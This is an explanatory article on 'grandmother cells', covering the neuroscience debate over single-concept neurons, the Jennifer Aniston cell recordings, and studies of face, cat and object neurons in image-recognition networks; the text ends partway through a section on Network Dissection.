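# Grandmother-cell neurons in vision models and language models

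## What is a grandmother cell, and what would one look like in an artificial network?

A grandmother cell is a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one specific person or thing, in whatever form it appears, and to nothing else. The usual example is a cell that becomes active when someone sees their grandmother, hears her voice or reads her name. Neuroscientists have argued since the late 1960s about whether such cells exist. The argument reached artificial neural networks in the 2010s, when researchers found single units in image-recognition programs that responded to faces, cats or other objects. It came up again when they began to examine language models, the programs that predict and generate text. In each case the question is whether a system stores each thing it can recognise in its own unit or as a pattern over many units, none of which means much alone.

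Engineers borrowed the word "neuron" from neuroscience to name the units of an artificial network. Below, "cell" means a biological neuron and "neuron" means an artificial one.

### A joke and a serious proposal

The name comes from a tall story that Jerome Lettvin, a neuroscientist at MIT, told his students around 1969. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) gives the version Lettvin wrote in a 1995 letter. In the story, Akakhi Akakhievitch, an obscure neurosurgeon in the Urals, finds some 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother, whether she appears alive or stuffed, upside down, in a photograph or in a caricature. He removes all of them from Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*. Portnoy wakes and remembers a red dress that walked around the house and the blintzes he ate on Thursday nights, but not who wore the dress or cooked the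 blintzes. He can still think of mothers in general, but not of his own. Akakhievitch then moves on to grandmother cells.

Lettvin did not know that a Polish neurophysiologist, Jerzy Konorski, had already proposed much the same thing in earnest. Konorski's book *Integrative Activity of the Brain* (1967) predicted single cells for faces, hands, emotional expressions and places, which he called "gnostic" cells, from the Greek for knowledge. He started from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's finding that cells further along the cat's visual pathway respond to more specific shapes and are less sensitive to their exact position. Konorski supposed that this progression continues until single cells represent whole objects. He also knew of monkeys that could no longer tell pictures apart after damage to one part of the temporal lobe, and of patients who had lost the ability to recognise faces. So he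 grouped his cells into "gnostic fields" and predicted that destroying one field would leave a person unable to recognise one category of things.

Gross, whose laboratory later recorded cells in monkeys that fired for hands and faces, considers gnostic cells and grandmother cells virtually identical. The philosopher of science Ann-Sophie Barwich disagrees in *The Value of Failure in Science* (2019). She argues that grandmother cells belong to a picture of the brain in which signals converge step by step on increasingly specialised cells, whereas Konorski's proposal fits better with small groups of cells that learn associations. This contrast is hard to reconcile with Gross's history, in which Konorski arrived at gnostic cells by extending that same step-by-step picture.

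The third early figure is Horace Barlow, a British vision scientist who published a "neuron doctrine" for perception in 1972. *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* quotes him attributing perception to the activity of "a rather small number of neurons selected from a very large population". He rejected the grandmother cell because he thought one cell could not carry all the aspects of what a person sees, and proposed that a few "cardinal" cells carry them together. The name played on the single "pontifical" cell to which William James, in 1890, had imagined consciousness attaching, since cardinals rank below the pope and are more numerous. Barlow later became more favorable to the term "grandmother cell". Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, quotes him as claiming that grandmother cells "can now be recorded from and studied reliably".

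Few others accepted the idea so readily. The term passed from laboratory jokes into journals in the early 1970s, and Gross notes that textbooks mostly use it as a "straw man or foil" to introduce the view that the brain spreads its codes over many cells. Because the term began as a joke, its meaning remained unclear, and Barwich points out that scientists never settled whether the cell should respond to *my* grandmother or to *a* grandmother. Lettvin's story is also inconsistent on this point, since the cells respond to any mother but Portnoy loses only his own.

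### Neurons in artificial networks

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, a = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, b the constant and f the function. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the network does its task well.

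A layer is a group of neurons that work side by side and pass their activations on to the next group. In an introductory article, Geoffrey Hinton describes the most common arrangement as a layer of input units, a layer of "hidden" units and a layer of output units. Modern networks have many hidden layers. The designers of a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories normally give it one output neuron per category and train each neuron to respond to its own. A grandmother neuron would therefore be a discovery only in a hidden layer, where nobody assigned meanings to the neurons.

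Researchers count different things as one neuron in different types of network. Many image networks are convolutional, meaning they slide a single set of weights, called a filter, across the image one small patch at a time. Each position yields one activation, so the filter produces a map of where some pattern occurs. Researchers often treat the whole filter as one neuron and use the highest or average value on its map as the activation. If such a "cat neuron" responds to a cat anywhere in the picture, much of its tolerance to position comes from the network's design, not from anything the network learned about cats.

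Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, which every layer updates. A typical layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's list separately. A language model's "neurons" are usually the neurons in its MLPs. Each neuron has a separate activation at every token, so a neuron for Paris might respond at the word itself, or only at a later word such as "there" that refers back to the city.

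### Localist, sparse and distributed codes

Suppose a network uses four neurons in a hidden layer to tell four people apart. The table gives invented activations for neurons 1 to 4, in order, under each of the codes that neuroscientists distinguish.

| Person | Localist code | Sparse code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 9, 0, 0, 0 | 9, 9, 0, 0 | 7, 6, 8, 3 |
| Ben | 0, 9, 0, 0 | 0, 9, 9, 0 | 3, 6, 4, 3 |
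| Cleo | 0, 0, 9, 0 | 0, 0, 9, 9 | 7, 2, 4, 5 |
| Dan | 0, 0, 0, 9 | 9, 0, 0, 9 | 3, 2, 8, 5 |

In the localist code, you can tell whether the person is Ada from neuron 1 alone. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) defines this scheme as one computing element for each entity. *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* (Földiák, 2002) compares it to a computer keyboard, which has a key for each letter.

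In the sparse code, neuron 1 narrows the choice to Ada or Dan, and another neuron is needed to tell them apart. Four neurons are too few to show real sparseness; in a layer of thousands, a sparse code would use a handful for each person. In the distributed code, every neuron is active for everybody, and every value a neuron takes occurs for more than one person. Neuron 1, for example, has the value 7 for both Ada and Cleo, so identifying someone requires the pattern across neurons.

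The network can still distinguish Ada from the others using that pattern. Adding the activations of neurons 1, 2 and 3 and subtracting that of neuron 4 gives 18 for Ada, 10 for Ben, and 8 for both Cleo and Dan. Researchers call such a weighted combination a direction because a layer's activations correspond to a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and the weights define a line through that space. Neurons in the next layer already compute weighted sums, so they can detect Ada from this direction about as easily as from a dedicated neuron. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, whether on one neuron or across many.

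The main reason to use a code that is harder to read than a localist one is that it can represent more things. In a localist code, a hundred on-or-off neurons can represent only a hundred people. If each person gets a different set of five neurons, the same hundred can distinguish about 75 million people, and if any pattern is allowed, 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰. Földiák and Endres (2008) add in *Sparse coding* that what a system learns about one item in a localist code stays with that item's neuron and doesn't carry over to similar items.

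A localist code lets a system attach a new response to an item after a single trial and represent several items at once without confusion. The sparse code in the table can't reliably represent two people at once, because Ada and Cleo together switch on all four neurons, and so do Ben and Dan. Földiák calls the people who only seem to be present "ghost" items. A dense distributed code can represent only one item at a time. Földiák thinks the brain uses sparse coding as a compromise between localist and dense codes.

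Whether a code is localist also depends on what it is meant to represent. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, illustrate this with a model of reading that has one unit for each letter in each position. The word "time" activates four units, each of which is also used for other words. The units are therefore a localist code for letters but a distributed code for words. A claim that a network has grandmother neurons means little unless it specifies what the neurons are meant to represent.

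Localist and distributed describe whole codes, while a single neuron is called monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Plaut and McClelland used an older word, "multiplex", for polysemantic neurons, and warned against confusing polysemanticity with sparseness. Even when very few neurons are active at any moment, each may still respond to several unrelated things. Much of the research on language models concerns polysemantic neurons, which many researchers explain by superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has neurons.

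### Four claims about one neuron

Akakhievitch's operation succeeds only because the cells he removes have several properties. Debates about grandmother cells often treat these properties as one, and later sections test them separately.

A grandmother cell responds to a particular person however she appears, so a grandmother neuron needs a recall close to 100%. Recall is the share of a concept's instances that activate the neuron strongly. Cells that look selective can fall well short of this. *Grandmother cells* (Thomas and French, 2016) describes recordings from 219 cells in the temporal lobe of a monkey, from a study where the monkey sorted pictures into trees and other things. The paper counts 57 of the cells as specific to one of the two categories, but none of the 57 responded to every picture in its category.

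His cells also respond to nothing else. Precision measures this as the share of a neuron's strong activations that the concept causes. A neuron can strongly prefer a concept and still have low precision. In a set of 10,000 photographs, 100 of them of the grandmother, a neuron might activate strongly for half of hers and 2% of the rest. It is 25 times as likely to respond strongly to a photograph of her as to any other, but 198 of its 248 strong activations come from other photographs, so its precision is about 20%. A researcher who looked only at the ten photographs with the highest activations might well see the grandmother in all of them and miss the low precision.

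Even perfect precision is shown only for the inputs tested. Plaut and McClelland raise this objection to claims about brain cells, since nobody can show that a cell responds to only one thing without testing it on all possible things. The objection applies to the most famous candidate for a grandmother cell, a cell in a patient's brain that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Artificial networks ease the problem because a researcher can run a million images through one and record every neuron, but some images always remain untested. Many researchers settle for a weaker notion, the concept neuron, whose strong activations mostly occur for one concept that people can name. This definition concerns only precision, so a concept neuron may miss most instances of its concept.

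When Akakhievitch removes the cells, the concept disappears too. This is a claim about the cells' causal role, which recording alone cannot establish. Thomas and French imagine a machine that measures a customer's weight, blood sugar and so on, then serves pie, salad, noodles or steak. An extra unit receives the same information and controls a light that turns red for pie and green for salad. The light tracks the choice but has no effect on the food served. A cell could likewise track a grandmother without affecting recognition. It could also be a bottleneck that recognition must pass through, or one of many contributors whose loss would barely be noticeable. Thomas and French think the last is the most likely.

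Their evidence comes from the monkey recordings. A computer program could tell from the cells' activity, 83% of the time, whether the animal had seen a tree. The program did not do significantly worse when the analysts left out the category-specific cells, but it did much worse when they left out 49 cells that responded to both categories but preferred one. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the analysts removed the cells only from the data, not from the monkey. The result is evidence of where the information about trees was available, but much weaker evidence of which cells the animal used. The direct experiment, called ablation, is easy in an artificial network. Researchers switch a neuron off, or fix it at its average activation, and measure what the network can no longer do.

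The strongest grandmother-cell claim is that a single neuron is solely responsible for recognizing a particular person or object. Almost nobody has defended this claim for brains. In Lettvin's story, the surgeon had to remove 18,000 cells, and Gross allows for many grandmother cells with the same response, so that losing one or two might go unnoticed. Földiák and Endres do not require a localist code to use only one cell for each item. The claim matters more for artificial networks, where a layer may have only a few hundred neurons and a researcher can check them all. Redundancy also makes ablations harder to interpret. If recognition survives the removal of a neuron, that neuron may have responded without contributing to recognition, or another neuron may have been doing the same work. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities only by removing several neurons together.

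## Have grandmother cells been found in the human brain?

Nobody has shown that a human brain cell responds to one person and to nothing else. The closest candidates are cells deep in the temporal lobe that respond to very different pictures of a particular person, and occasionally to the person's written name. The researchers who discovered them think each cell probably responds to several things. A few other researchers argue that the recordings are also consistent with grandmother cells.

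### The Jennifer Aniston cell

Researchers rarely get to record single cells in a living person's brain, but they can when drugs fail to control a patient's epilepsy and surgeons implant electrodes for a week or so to find where the seizures begin. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, reported on eight such patients. Doctors chose the electrode sites for medical reasons. Thin wires at the electrode tips picked up cells in the medial temporal lobe, the inner part of the temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and which people need to form lasting memories.

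Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, including some that the researchers chose after interviewing the patient. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time. The researchers then identified the pictures that had made a cell fire. In a second session, they showed three to eight different views of each person or thing in those pictures, for an average of about 89 pictures.

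The researchers counted spikes, the brief electrical pulses that cells signal with, between 0.3 and 1 second after a picture appeared. They recorded 993 signals, of which 343 came from single cells and 650 from small clusters of neighbouring cells whose spikes they couldn't separate. They counted a signal as responding to a picture if its median spike count over the six showings was at least two and was more than five standard deviations above its usual activity before a picture. By this strict standard, 132 of the signals responded to at least one picture, and on average those 132 responded to only 2.8% of the pictures.

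One cell in the left hippocampus responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, and very weakly or not at all to the other 80 pictures. It produced about five spikes when she appeared alone and was almost silent the rest of the time. It did not respond to photographs of Aniston with Brad Pitt, which the researchers counted among the "other" pictures when they scored the cell. If those photographs are counted as pictures of Aniston, the cell's precision in that session is still perfect but its recall is not.

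Another patient had a cell that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, and to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to other images of Catwoman. It also responded to her written name, which looks nothing like her face, so no simple visual feature can explain the response. In a third recording, a cluster of cells responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house, so the response apparently depended on what the patient believed the building was.

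Only eight of the 132 responsive signals were selective for both an individual and its name, while 51 showed what the researchers called invariance. To test for invariance, they compared a signal's responses to, say, the seven Aniston photographs with its responses to 99 random sets of seven pictures. The signal passed only if the real set scored higher than all 99 random sets. A signal that responds clearly more strongly to one person can pass this test while still responding to others, and eight of the 51 responded to two different people or to a person and an object.

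### Why the discoverers rejected the grandmother-cell reading

In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues gave three reasons for doubting that they had found grandmother cells. Some cells responded to more than one person or thing. The sessions lasted only about half an hour, too short to test more than a tiny fraction of what a patient might recognise. They had also quickly found pictures that set off these cells, which would have been very lucky if each cell responded to only one thing.

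If each cell responded to only one person or thing, researchers would need luck to find a cell that responds to any of their pictures. In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues report sessions that averaged 42 signals and 88 pictures. Suppose a patient knows 10,000 people and things, and every picture shows a different one. A session should then turn up about 0.4 responsive signals (42 × 88/10,000), but the average was about eight.

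The discoverers also had direct evidence that some of these cells respond to more than one person. In Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* (2013), Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, Itzhak Fried and Christof Koch report that when they tested the Aniston cell again the next day with more pictures related to her, it also fired to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*. A cell that responded to Luke Skywalker also fired to Yoda, and another fired to Quian Quiroga and to colleagues of his who had worked with the patient. The three researchers think that calling the first cell a grandmother cell for the two blonde women in *Friends* would turn the question into one about words, and they prefer the term "concept cells". They suggest that the brain may link two related concepts in memory through cells that respond to both.

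### Where the estimate of 50 to 150 things comes from

In 2008 the same group published a fuller reply, *Sparse but not "Grandmother-cell" Coding in the Medial Temporal Lobe*. Plaut and McClelland cite it for the estimate that each cell in this region responds to 50 to 150 different objects. The estimate comes from the 2006 analysis by Waydo and colleagues and is a count of things a person knows, so several photographs of Aniston count once.

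They wanted to know a cell's sparseness, *a*, meaning the share of all the things a person knows that set the cell off. For a grandmother cell, *a* is one divided by the number of things the person knows. If a cell responds to *s* of *S* pictures, and every value of *a* was equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability density

f(a) = (S + 1) · C(S, s) · aˢ · (1 − a)ˢ′, with s′ = S − s,

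where C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose *s* pictures from *S*. A cell that responds to one picture in 100 gives a curve that peaks at 1%. Even a cell that responds to none of the 100 gets an average estimate of about 1%, because 100 pictures can't reveal much about rarer responses. So the researchers combined all the signals in a session, using the number of pictures that set off at least one of them. They did this for 34 sessions with 11 patients.

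The average estimate was 0.54%. They multiplied this by 10,000 to 30,000, a published estimate of how many objects a typical adult recognises, and got roughly 50 to 150 objects per cell. The result depends heavily on choices made in the analysis. The table shows the same multiplication for other values from the analysis, assuming, as they did, about a billion cells in the region.

| Sparseness | How they got it | Things per cell | Cells per thing |
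|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23% | Peak of the curve, strict threshold for a response | 23–69 | 2.3 million |
| 0.54% | Average, strict threshold | 54–162 | 5.4 million |
| 0.9% | Average, strict threshold, without half of the unresponsive signals | 90–270 | 9 million |
| 1.2% | Average, looser threshold | 120–360 | 12 million |

Waydo and colleagues consider their figure an upper bound. A recording electrode may have more than 100 cells within range, but researchers usually detect only one to five, because most of the others stay silent for the whole session. The silent cells presumably respond to fewer things than the detected ones. The patients also saw people and places they knew well, which tend to cause more responses.

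Their model also assumes that all cells are equally sparse, and their own check casts some doubt on this. At a sparseness of 0.54%, it predicts that about 16 signals per session will respond to a total of about 18 pictures. In the real sessions, about eight signals responded to 16 pictures. Waydo and colleagues thought the model fitted well, but finding half as many responsive signals for nearly as many pictures is what you would expect if some cells respond to many things and others to very few.

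In *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, the physicists Collins and Jin reanalysed the 2005 data on that assumption. They concluded that fewer than 5% of the detected cells belong to a widely responding group and that the rest respond very rarely. There may also be 30 silent cells for every cell recorded. After allowing for these, they found that the rare responders could represent 100,000 or more categories, enough for them to be grandmother cells.

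If the earlier calculation includes silent cells, 30 times as many cells are in range, and a session should produce about 11 responsive ones even if each responds to only one thing in 10,000. That is close to the eight that researchers found. The argument from luck therefore fails if most silent cells are grandmother cells whose picture wasn't shown. Nobody knows whether they are, since a cell might be silent for other reasons. The response to Lisa Kudrow remains a problem either way.

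The discoverers' later figures are more compatible with grandmother cells than the "50 to 150" figure is. In the Scientific American article, they write that a typical person remembers no more than 10,000 concepts and that as few as 18,000 cells might represent each one. That would take 180 million cells out of a billion, so each concept could have its own cells.

### The dispute over localist coding

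The best-known defender of grandmother cells is Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol. He set out his case in *Psychological Review* in 2009 and answered critics there in 2010. In a later blog post, *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, he describes a theory that applies only to familiar things. In this theory, a cell responds most strongly to one familiar person, object or word, and may respond more weakly to similar ones. Recognition happens when the cell's activity passes a threshold. He also cites his own simulations, in which artificial networks learned highly selective neurons.

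The Aniston cell's response to Lisa Kudrow need not count against Bowers's theory, because the theory concerns what a cell "codes for", and a cell can respond to more than that. Plaut and McClelland object that Bowers never defines "codes for". They suspect he means where the brain stores knowledge, which depends on the connections between cells. Recordings show only activity, and a cell could respond selectively whether the brain stores the relevant knowledge in one place or in many. This seems right, and it weakens the recordings as evidence for Bowers's theory without showing that the theory is false.

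Bowers also suggested that the 50 to 150 stimuli might all be of the same person. Plaut and McClelland show that this misreads the estimate, which counts distinct things. If a cell with a sparseness of 0.2% responded to only one thing, the subject would know only 500 things (1/0.002). Their argument doesn't apply to Collins and Jin, who dispute the percentage itself.

The other main disagreement is about what counts as one thing. Plaut and McClelland point out that people see a particular slice of toast only once, so nobody could have a cell for it before seeing it. A localist must therefore assign cells to classes such as toast. But slices of toast differ in bread, browning and spread, and however finely the localist divides the class, one cell will represent things that a person sometimes needs to tell apart.

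Bowers answered the worry that the brain would run out of cells by arguing that it needs a dedicated cell only for what a person can identify. Someone who can't tell one tulip from another needs only a general tulip cell, and can still see the details of each flower because many other cells in the visual system are active at the same time. Bowers therefore accepts that a distributed pattern carries much of what people see, so the dispute is mostly about the final step of recognition.

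Le Chang and Doris Tsao (2017) found cells in monkeys that each responded to one dimension of a 50-dimensional "face space". About 200 cells together identified a face, and Chang and Tsao concluded that single cells do not encode individual faces. Bowers similarly points out that the monkeys didn't know the people whose faces they saw, so the experiment could not have found cells for familiar individuals.

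Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010) argue in *Measuring sparseness in the brain* that grandmother-cell, localist and distributed codes lie on one continuum and are hard to tell apart in real data, so it makes more sense to measure how sparse a code is than to assign it to a category. They think the brain probably uses distributed codes in early sensory areas and sparser codes in later areas. Within the medial temporal lobe, how sparse the code appears may depend on the experiment. Valdez, Papesh and colleagues showed patients each view of an object only six times and found a notably distributed code (*Distributed representation of visual objects by single neurons in the human brain*).

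### Do people need these cells to recognise anyone?

Thomas and French argue that even a perfectly selective cell might have little effect on recognition. They base this partly on the monkey recordings with trees, which Thomas, Van Hulle and Vogels analysed in 2002. Leaving out the selective cells made little difference in that analysis, probably because each responded to so few trees that even together they didn't cover the category. Thomas and French also looked for patients who had lost only the ability to recognise one familiar person or object, and found none. A review of 79 patients described losses of broad categories, mostly of living things.

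The lack of patients who have lost the ability to recognize just one person is weak evidence against grandmother cells. If thousands of cells represent each person and are scattered among other cells, no stroke or injury would destroy only those cells.

The patient H.M. provides better evidence about the medial temporal lobe. In 1953 a surgeon removed his hippocampus and neighbouring tissue on both sides to treat his epilepsy. He could no longer form lasting memories, but he still recognised people and objects he had known before. In the Scientific American article, the discoverers of the Aniston cell therefore say that their patient probably did not need it to recognise Aniston or remember who she was. They think such cells help to form new memories about people, whereas in Lettvin's story removing the cells erased the patient's concept of the person.

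### Recordings in different contexts

In rats and monkeys, many hippocampal cells change their responses when the surroundings or the task change. If human concept cells did the same, the Aniston cell might represent a particular memory involving Aniston. Collins and Jin raise this possibility and note that such a cell would be easy to mistake for one that represents Aniston herself.

Rey, Panagiotaropoulos, Quian Quiroga and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested whether context changes how single neurons respond in nine patients. In most sessions they chose two people, at least one of whom had made a cell fire, and put each into two short stories with different times, places and events. In one story, the narrator meets Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas. In a few sessions they kept a place constant and changed the people.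 The patients learned the stories and then told them from memory.

While patients learned the stories, 33 of 737 signals responded more to one of the two people or places, and only one of the 33 responded differently to the two stories. The other 704 signals did not distinguish the stories. The researchers could analyse 22 of the 33 signals while patients retold the stories. None of the 22 responded differently to the two stories, although six also no longer clearly distinguished the two people or places. A program that used all the signals identified the person or place 84% of the time but guessed the story no better than chance. The patients saw the same picture of a person in both stories, which could have made the responses more alike, but they saw no picture of that person when retelling the stories.

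Another group, in Bonn, found somewhat more sensitivity to context. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, recorded 3,109 cells in 16 patients. The patients read a question such as "Bigger?" or "Like better?", then saw two pictures and chose the one that fitted. Of the 597 cells whose activity depended on the picture, 524 were unaffected by the question and 73 also varied with it. One of the 73 responded to a picture of a hamburger, and responded more strongly when the question was which thing the patient had last seen in real life. Only 50 cells responded to particular combinations of picture and question.

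In the hippocampus, the responses of 21% of the picture cells also varied with the question, compared with one cell in 33 in the story experiment. This is probably because the questions changed what patients had to do with the picture, while the stories changed only its setting. *Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations* (Donoghue, Cao and colleagues, 2023) also reported that cells in this region can change what they represent between a spatial task and a memory task.

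These experiments make it less likely that concept cells represent single episodes, and they bring the cells closer to meeting the "however presented" part of the grandmother-cell definition. They provide little evidence about the "and nothing else" part, because Rey and colleagues compared only two people or places in a session and Bausch and colleagues compared only four pictures.

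## What did the face, cat and object neurons of the 2010s show?

The best-known report of a face neuron is *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2012), by Le, Ranzato and colleagues at Google and Stanford, who were inspired by the grandmother cell. They cited the Aniston-cell recordings and asked whether a network could develop a similarly specific neuron from unlabelled pictures. They thought that if it could, a baby might in principle learn to group faces together just by seeing many of them, without anyone correcting or rewarding it.

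### The face neuron

The training data were 10 million colour frames of 200 by 200 pixels, one from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The network was a sparse autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input while keeping most of its activity low. (The sparse autoencoders that researchers now use on language models apply the same idea to a model's activations instead of to pictures.)

Its nine layers were three copies of a three-layer stage. In the first layer of a stage, each neuron computes a weighted sum over a small window of the input. The second layer pools neighbouring neurons by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, so its activations change little when a pattern moves slightly. The third adjusts each activation relative to those around it. For each stage, training minimised

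Σᵢ ( ‖W₂W₁ᵀxᵢ − xᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀxᵢ)²) ),

where xᵢ is the i-th input, W₁ holds the weights that turn it into activations, and W₂ holds the weights that turn those back into a reconstruction. The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, Hⱼ pools a group of neighbouring neurons, ε is a small constant, and λ, set to 0.1, fixes the price of activity, which favours codes with few active groups. The network had a billion adjustable connections, and training occupied 1,000 machines for three days. It was not convolutional, so its designers built in less tolerance to position.

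Le and colleagues tested the neurons on 13,026 pictures of faces and 23,974 other images drawn at random from ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs. For each neuron, they tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activation and counted how often an image that activated it above the threshold showed a face. They reported the result for the best neuron at its best threshold.

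That neuron classified 81.7% of the 37,000 images correctly. Always answering "no face" gets 64.8% right, the share of images without a face. As another baseline, Le and colleagues took 100,000 random patches from the training images and scored each test image by its similarity to each patch. The best of these "linear filters" reached 74%. They ran the same test for human bodies and cat faces, with the same proportion of positive images.

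| Concept | Test images | Always "no" | Best neuron before training | Best linear filter | Best neuron after training | Images that neuron got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 37,000 | 64.8% | 67.0% | 74.0% | 81.7% | about 6,770 |
| Human bodies | 37,000 | 64.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% | 76.7% | about 8,620 |
| Cat faces | 28,409 | 64.8% | 66.0% | 67.8% | 74.8% | about 7,160 |

Le and colleagues chose the neuron and its threshold using the test images, which makes the scores somewhat too high. The effect is probably small, because the same search through the untrained network found a neuron only about two points better than always answering "no face".

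In a better check of the face neuron, Le and colleagues used a face-detection program to remove the training frames that contained a face, then trained the network again. The best neuron reached 72.5% accuracy, no better than a linear filter. So the original neuron depended on the network having seen faces, not just on its architecture or the amount of video it was trained on.

Le and colleagues reported accuracy, not precision and recall, but the number of errors sets limits on both. If all 6,770 errors were missed faces, the neuron's recall was 48% and its precision 100%. If they were all false alarms, its recall was 100% and its precision 66%. Precision would be lower in most collections of pictures, because a third of the test images were faces, a larger share than usual. If half the errors were misses and half were false alarms, then in a collection where 3% of the pictures show a face,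 only about one in seven of the neuron's strong activations would come from a face.

The neuron had some of the tolerance that a grandmother cell needs. Its average response stayed high when the researchers shifted and resized ten face pictures, and when they used pictures of ten heads turning to the side. But it responded to faces in general, and nobody tested whether any neuron in the network responded selectively to one person.

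### Two ways of seeing what a neuron responds to

Le and colleagues also collected the 48 test images that activated the face neuron most, and computed an artificial image to activate it as strongly as possible. Most claims about object neurons from this period rely on one of these two methods.

Collecting a neuron's top images is easy, but *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) pointed out that someone has to decide how many to keep and what they have in common, and that often only part of each image matters. If the top images all show birds against the sky, the neuron might respond to the birds or to the sky. Top images can also hide low precision, as with the photographs of the grandmother, because they are a small share of the images tested. Le and colleagues' 48 top images were only 0.13% of the test set.

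Erhan and colleagues proposed the second method, activation maximisation, which looks for

x* = argmax h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

where h(x) is the neuron's activation for image x, and ρ fixes the image's overall size so that the search can't win just by making every pixel more extreme. The search starts from random pixels. At each step, the program calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the activation, moves all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and rescales the image. It stops when the activation no longer rises much. Ordinary training adjusts the weights and leaves the images alone, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

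In principle this solves the problem of the birds and the sky, because the search adds only what raises the activation. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the method's advantage as separating what causes a neuron's response from what merely accompanies the cause. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starting images for each neuron, and most led to roughly the same pattern.

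Their networks were small, though, trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images 12 pixels wide. In larger networks, the optimised image can depend on the starting image and the exact objective. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) reproduces three images optimised for a single neuron. They seem to contain cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies, so a researcher who had run the search only once might have called the neuron a cat neuron.

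The optimised images also tend to look unnatural, with extreme pixel values and fine repeating patterns, so researchers usually add a penalty that favours smoother or more realistic images. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) searched only among images that a second network could generate, and the results look almost real. But some of what people recognise in these images may come from the generator and not from the neuron.

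Two experiments tested whether these optimised images help people understand a neuron. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants saw images that strongly activate a filter, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it. With optimised images they were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ordinary photographs that strongly activated the filter, they were more accurate, faster and more confident. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested people's understanding of causes directly by asking which of two patches, when covered up, would change a neuron's activation more. Optimised images gave no substantial advantage there either.

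### Object neurons in a network trained on scenes

The face neuron came from a network trained without labels. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) instead trained a convolutional network on 2.4 million photographs labelled only by the kind of place they showed. There were 205 kinds, such as bedrooms and bookstores. They compared this network with one of the same design trained on 1,000 kinds of object.

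They first tested which parts of a photograph the network needs to recognise a scene. They cut each photograph into segments and removed them one by one, always choosing the segment that mattered least, until the network no longer recognised the scene. When they did this with segments that people had labelled, the bed remained in 87% of bedrooms and the bookcase in 96% of bookstores.

Zhou and colleagues improved on the method of collecting the images that activated a neuron most. They covered a small square of each image at about 5,000 positions in turn and recorded how much the neuron's activation changed, which showed roughly which region mattered. Online workers then saw the top 60 images for each neuron with that region highlighted, wrote down what the images had in common, and marked those that didn't fit. Zhou and colleagues defined a neuron's precision as the share of images that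 fitted, and about 60% of the neurons in each layer scored above 75%.

This test is much easier to pass than one that measures precision over all of a neuron's strong activations. It covers only the 60 strongest responses, and the workers chose the concept after seeing them. It also ignores recall, since nobody checked how many lamps failed to activate a "lamp" neuron. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) later measured misses and false alarms over a whole dataset and reached a much less favourable conclusion.

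Still, the workers' labels showed that a network can develop object neurons without receiving object labels. In the last convolutional layer, 141 of the 256 neurons detected objects. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech put the number at 151, compared with 59 for the network trained on objects. The scene network seems to have learned the objects that help to tell scenes apart. The number of neurons for an object correlated at 0.84 with how often that object was the most informative one for identifying a scene, and at 0.54 with how often it appeared in the pictures.

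The network had several neurons for some kinds of object, with fifteen responding to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps. Each lamp neuron responded most strongly to a particular type of lamp, and the people neurons differed in the size of the people they responded to or in what those people were doing. If each lamp neuron covers only some lamps, none can have a recall close to 100% for lamps in general. One could reply that "lamp" is the wrong concept and that the network has a neuron for each of several kinds of lamp. The toast and tulip examples raised the same difficulty about what counts as one thing.

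### Network Dissection

Naming neurons by hand becomes impractical for large networks, and different people use different names. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the naming in *Network Dissection*. They assembled images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. They then treated each neuron as a detector that marks the pixels showing one of these concepts.

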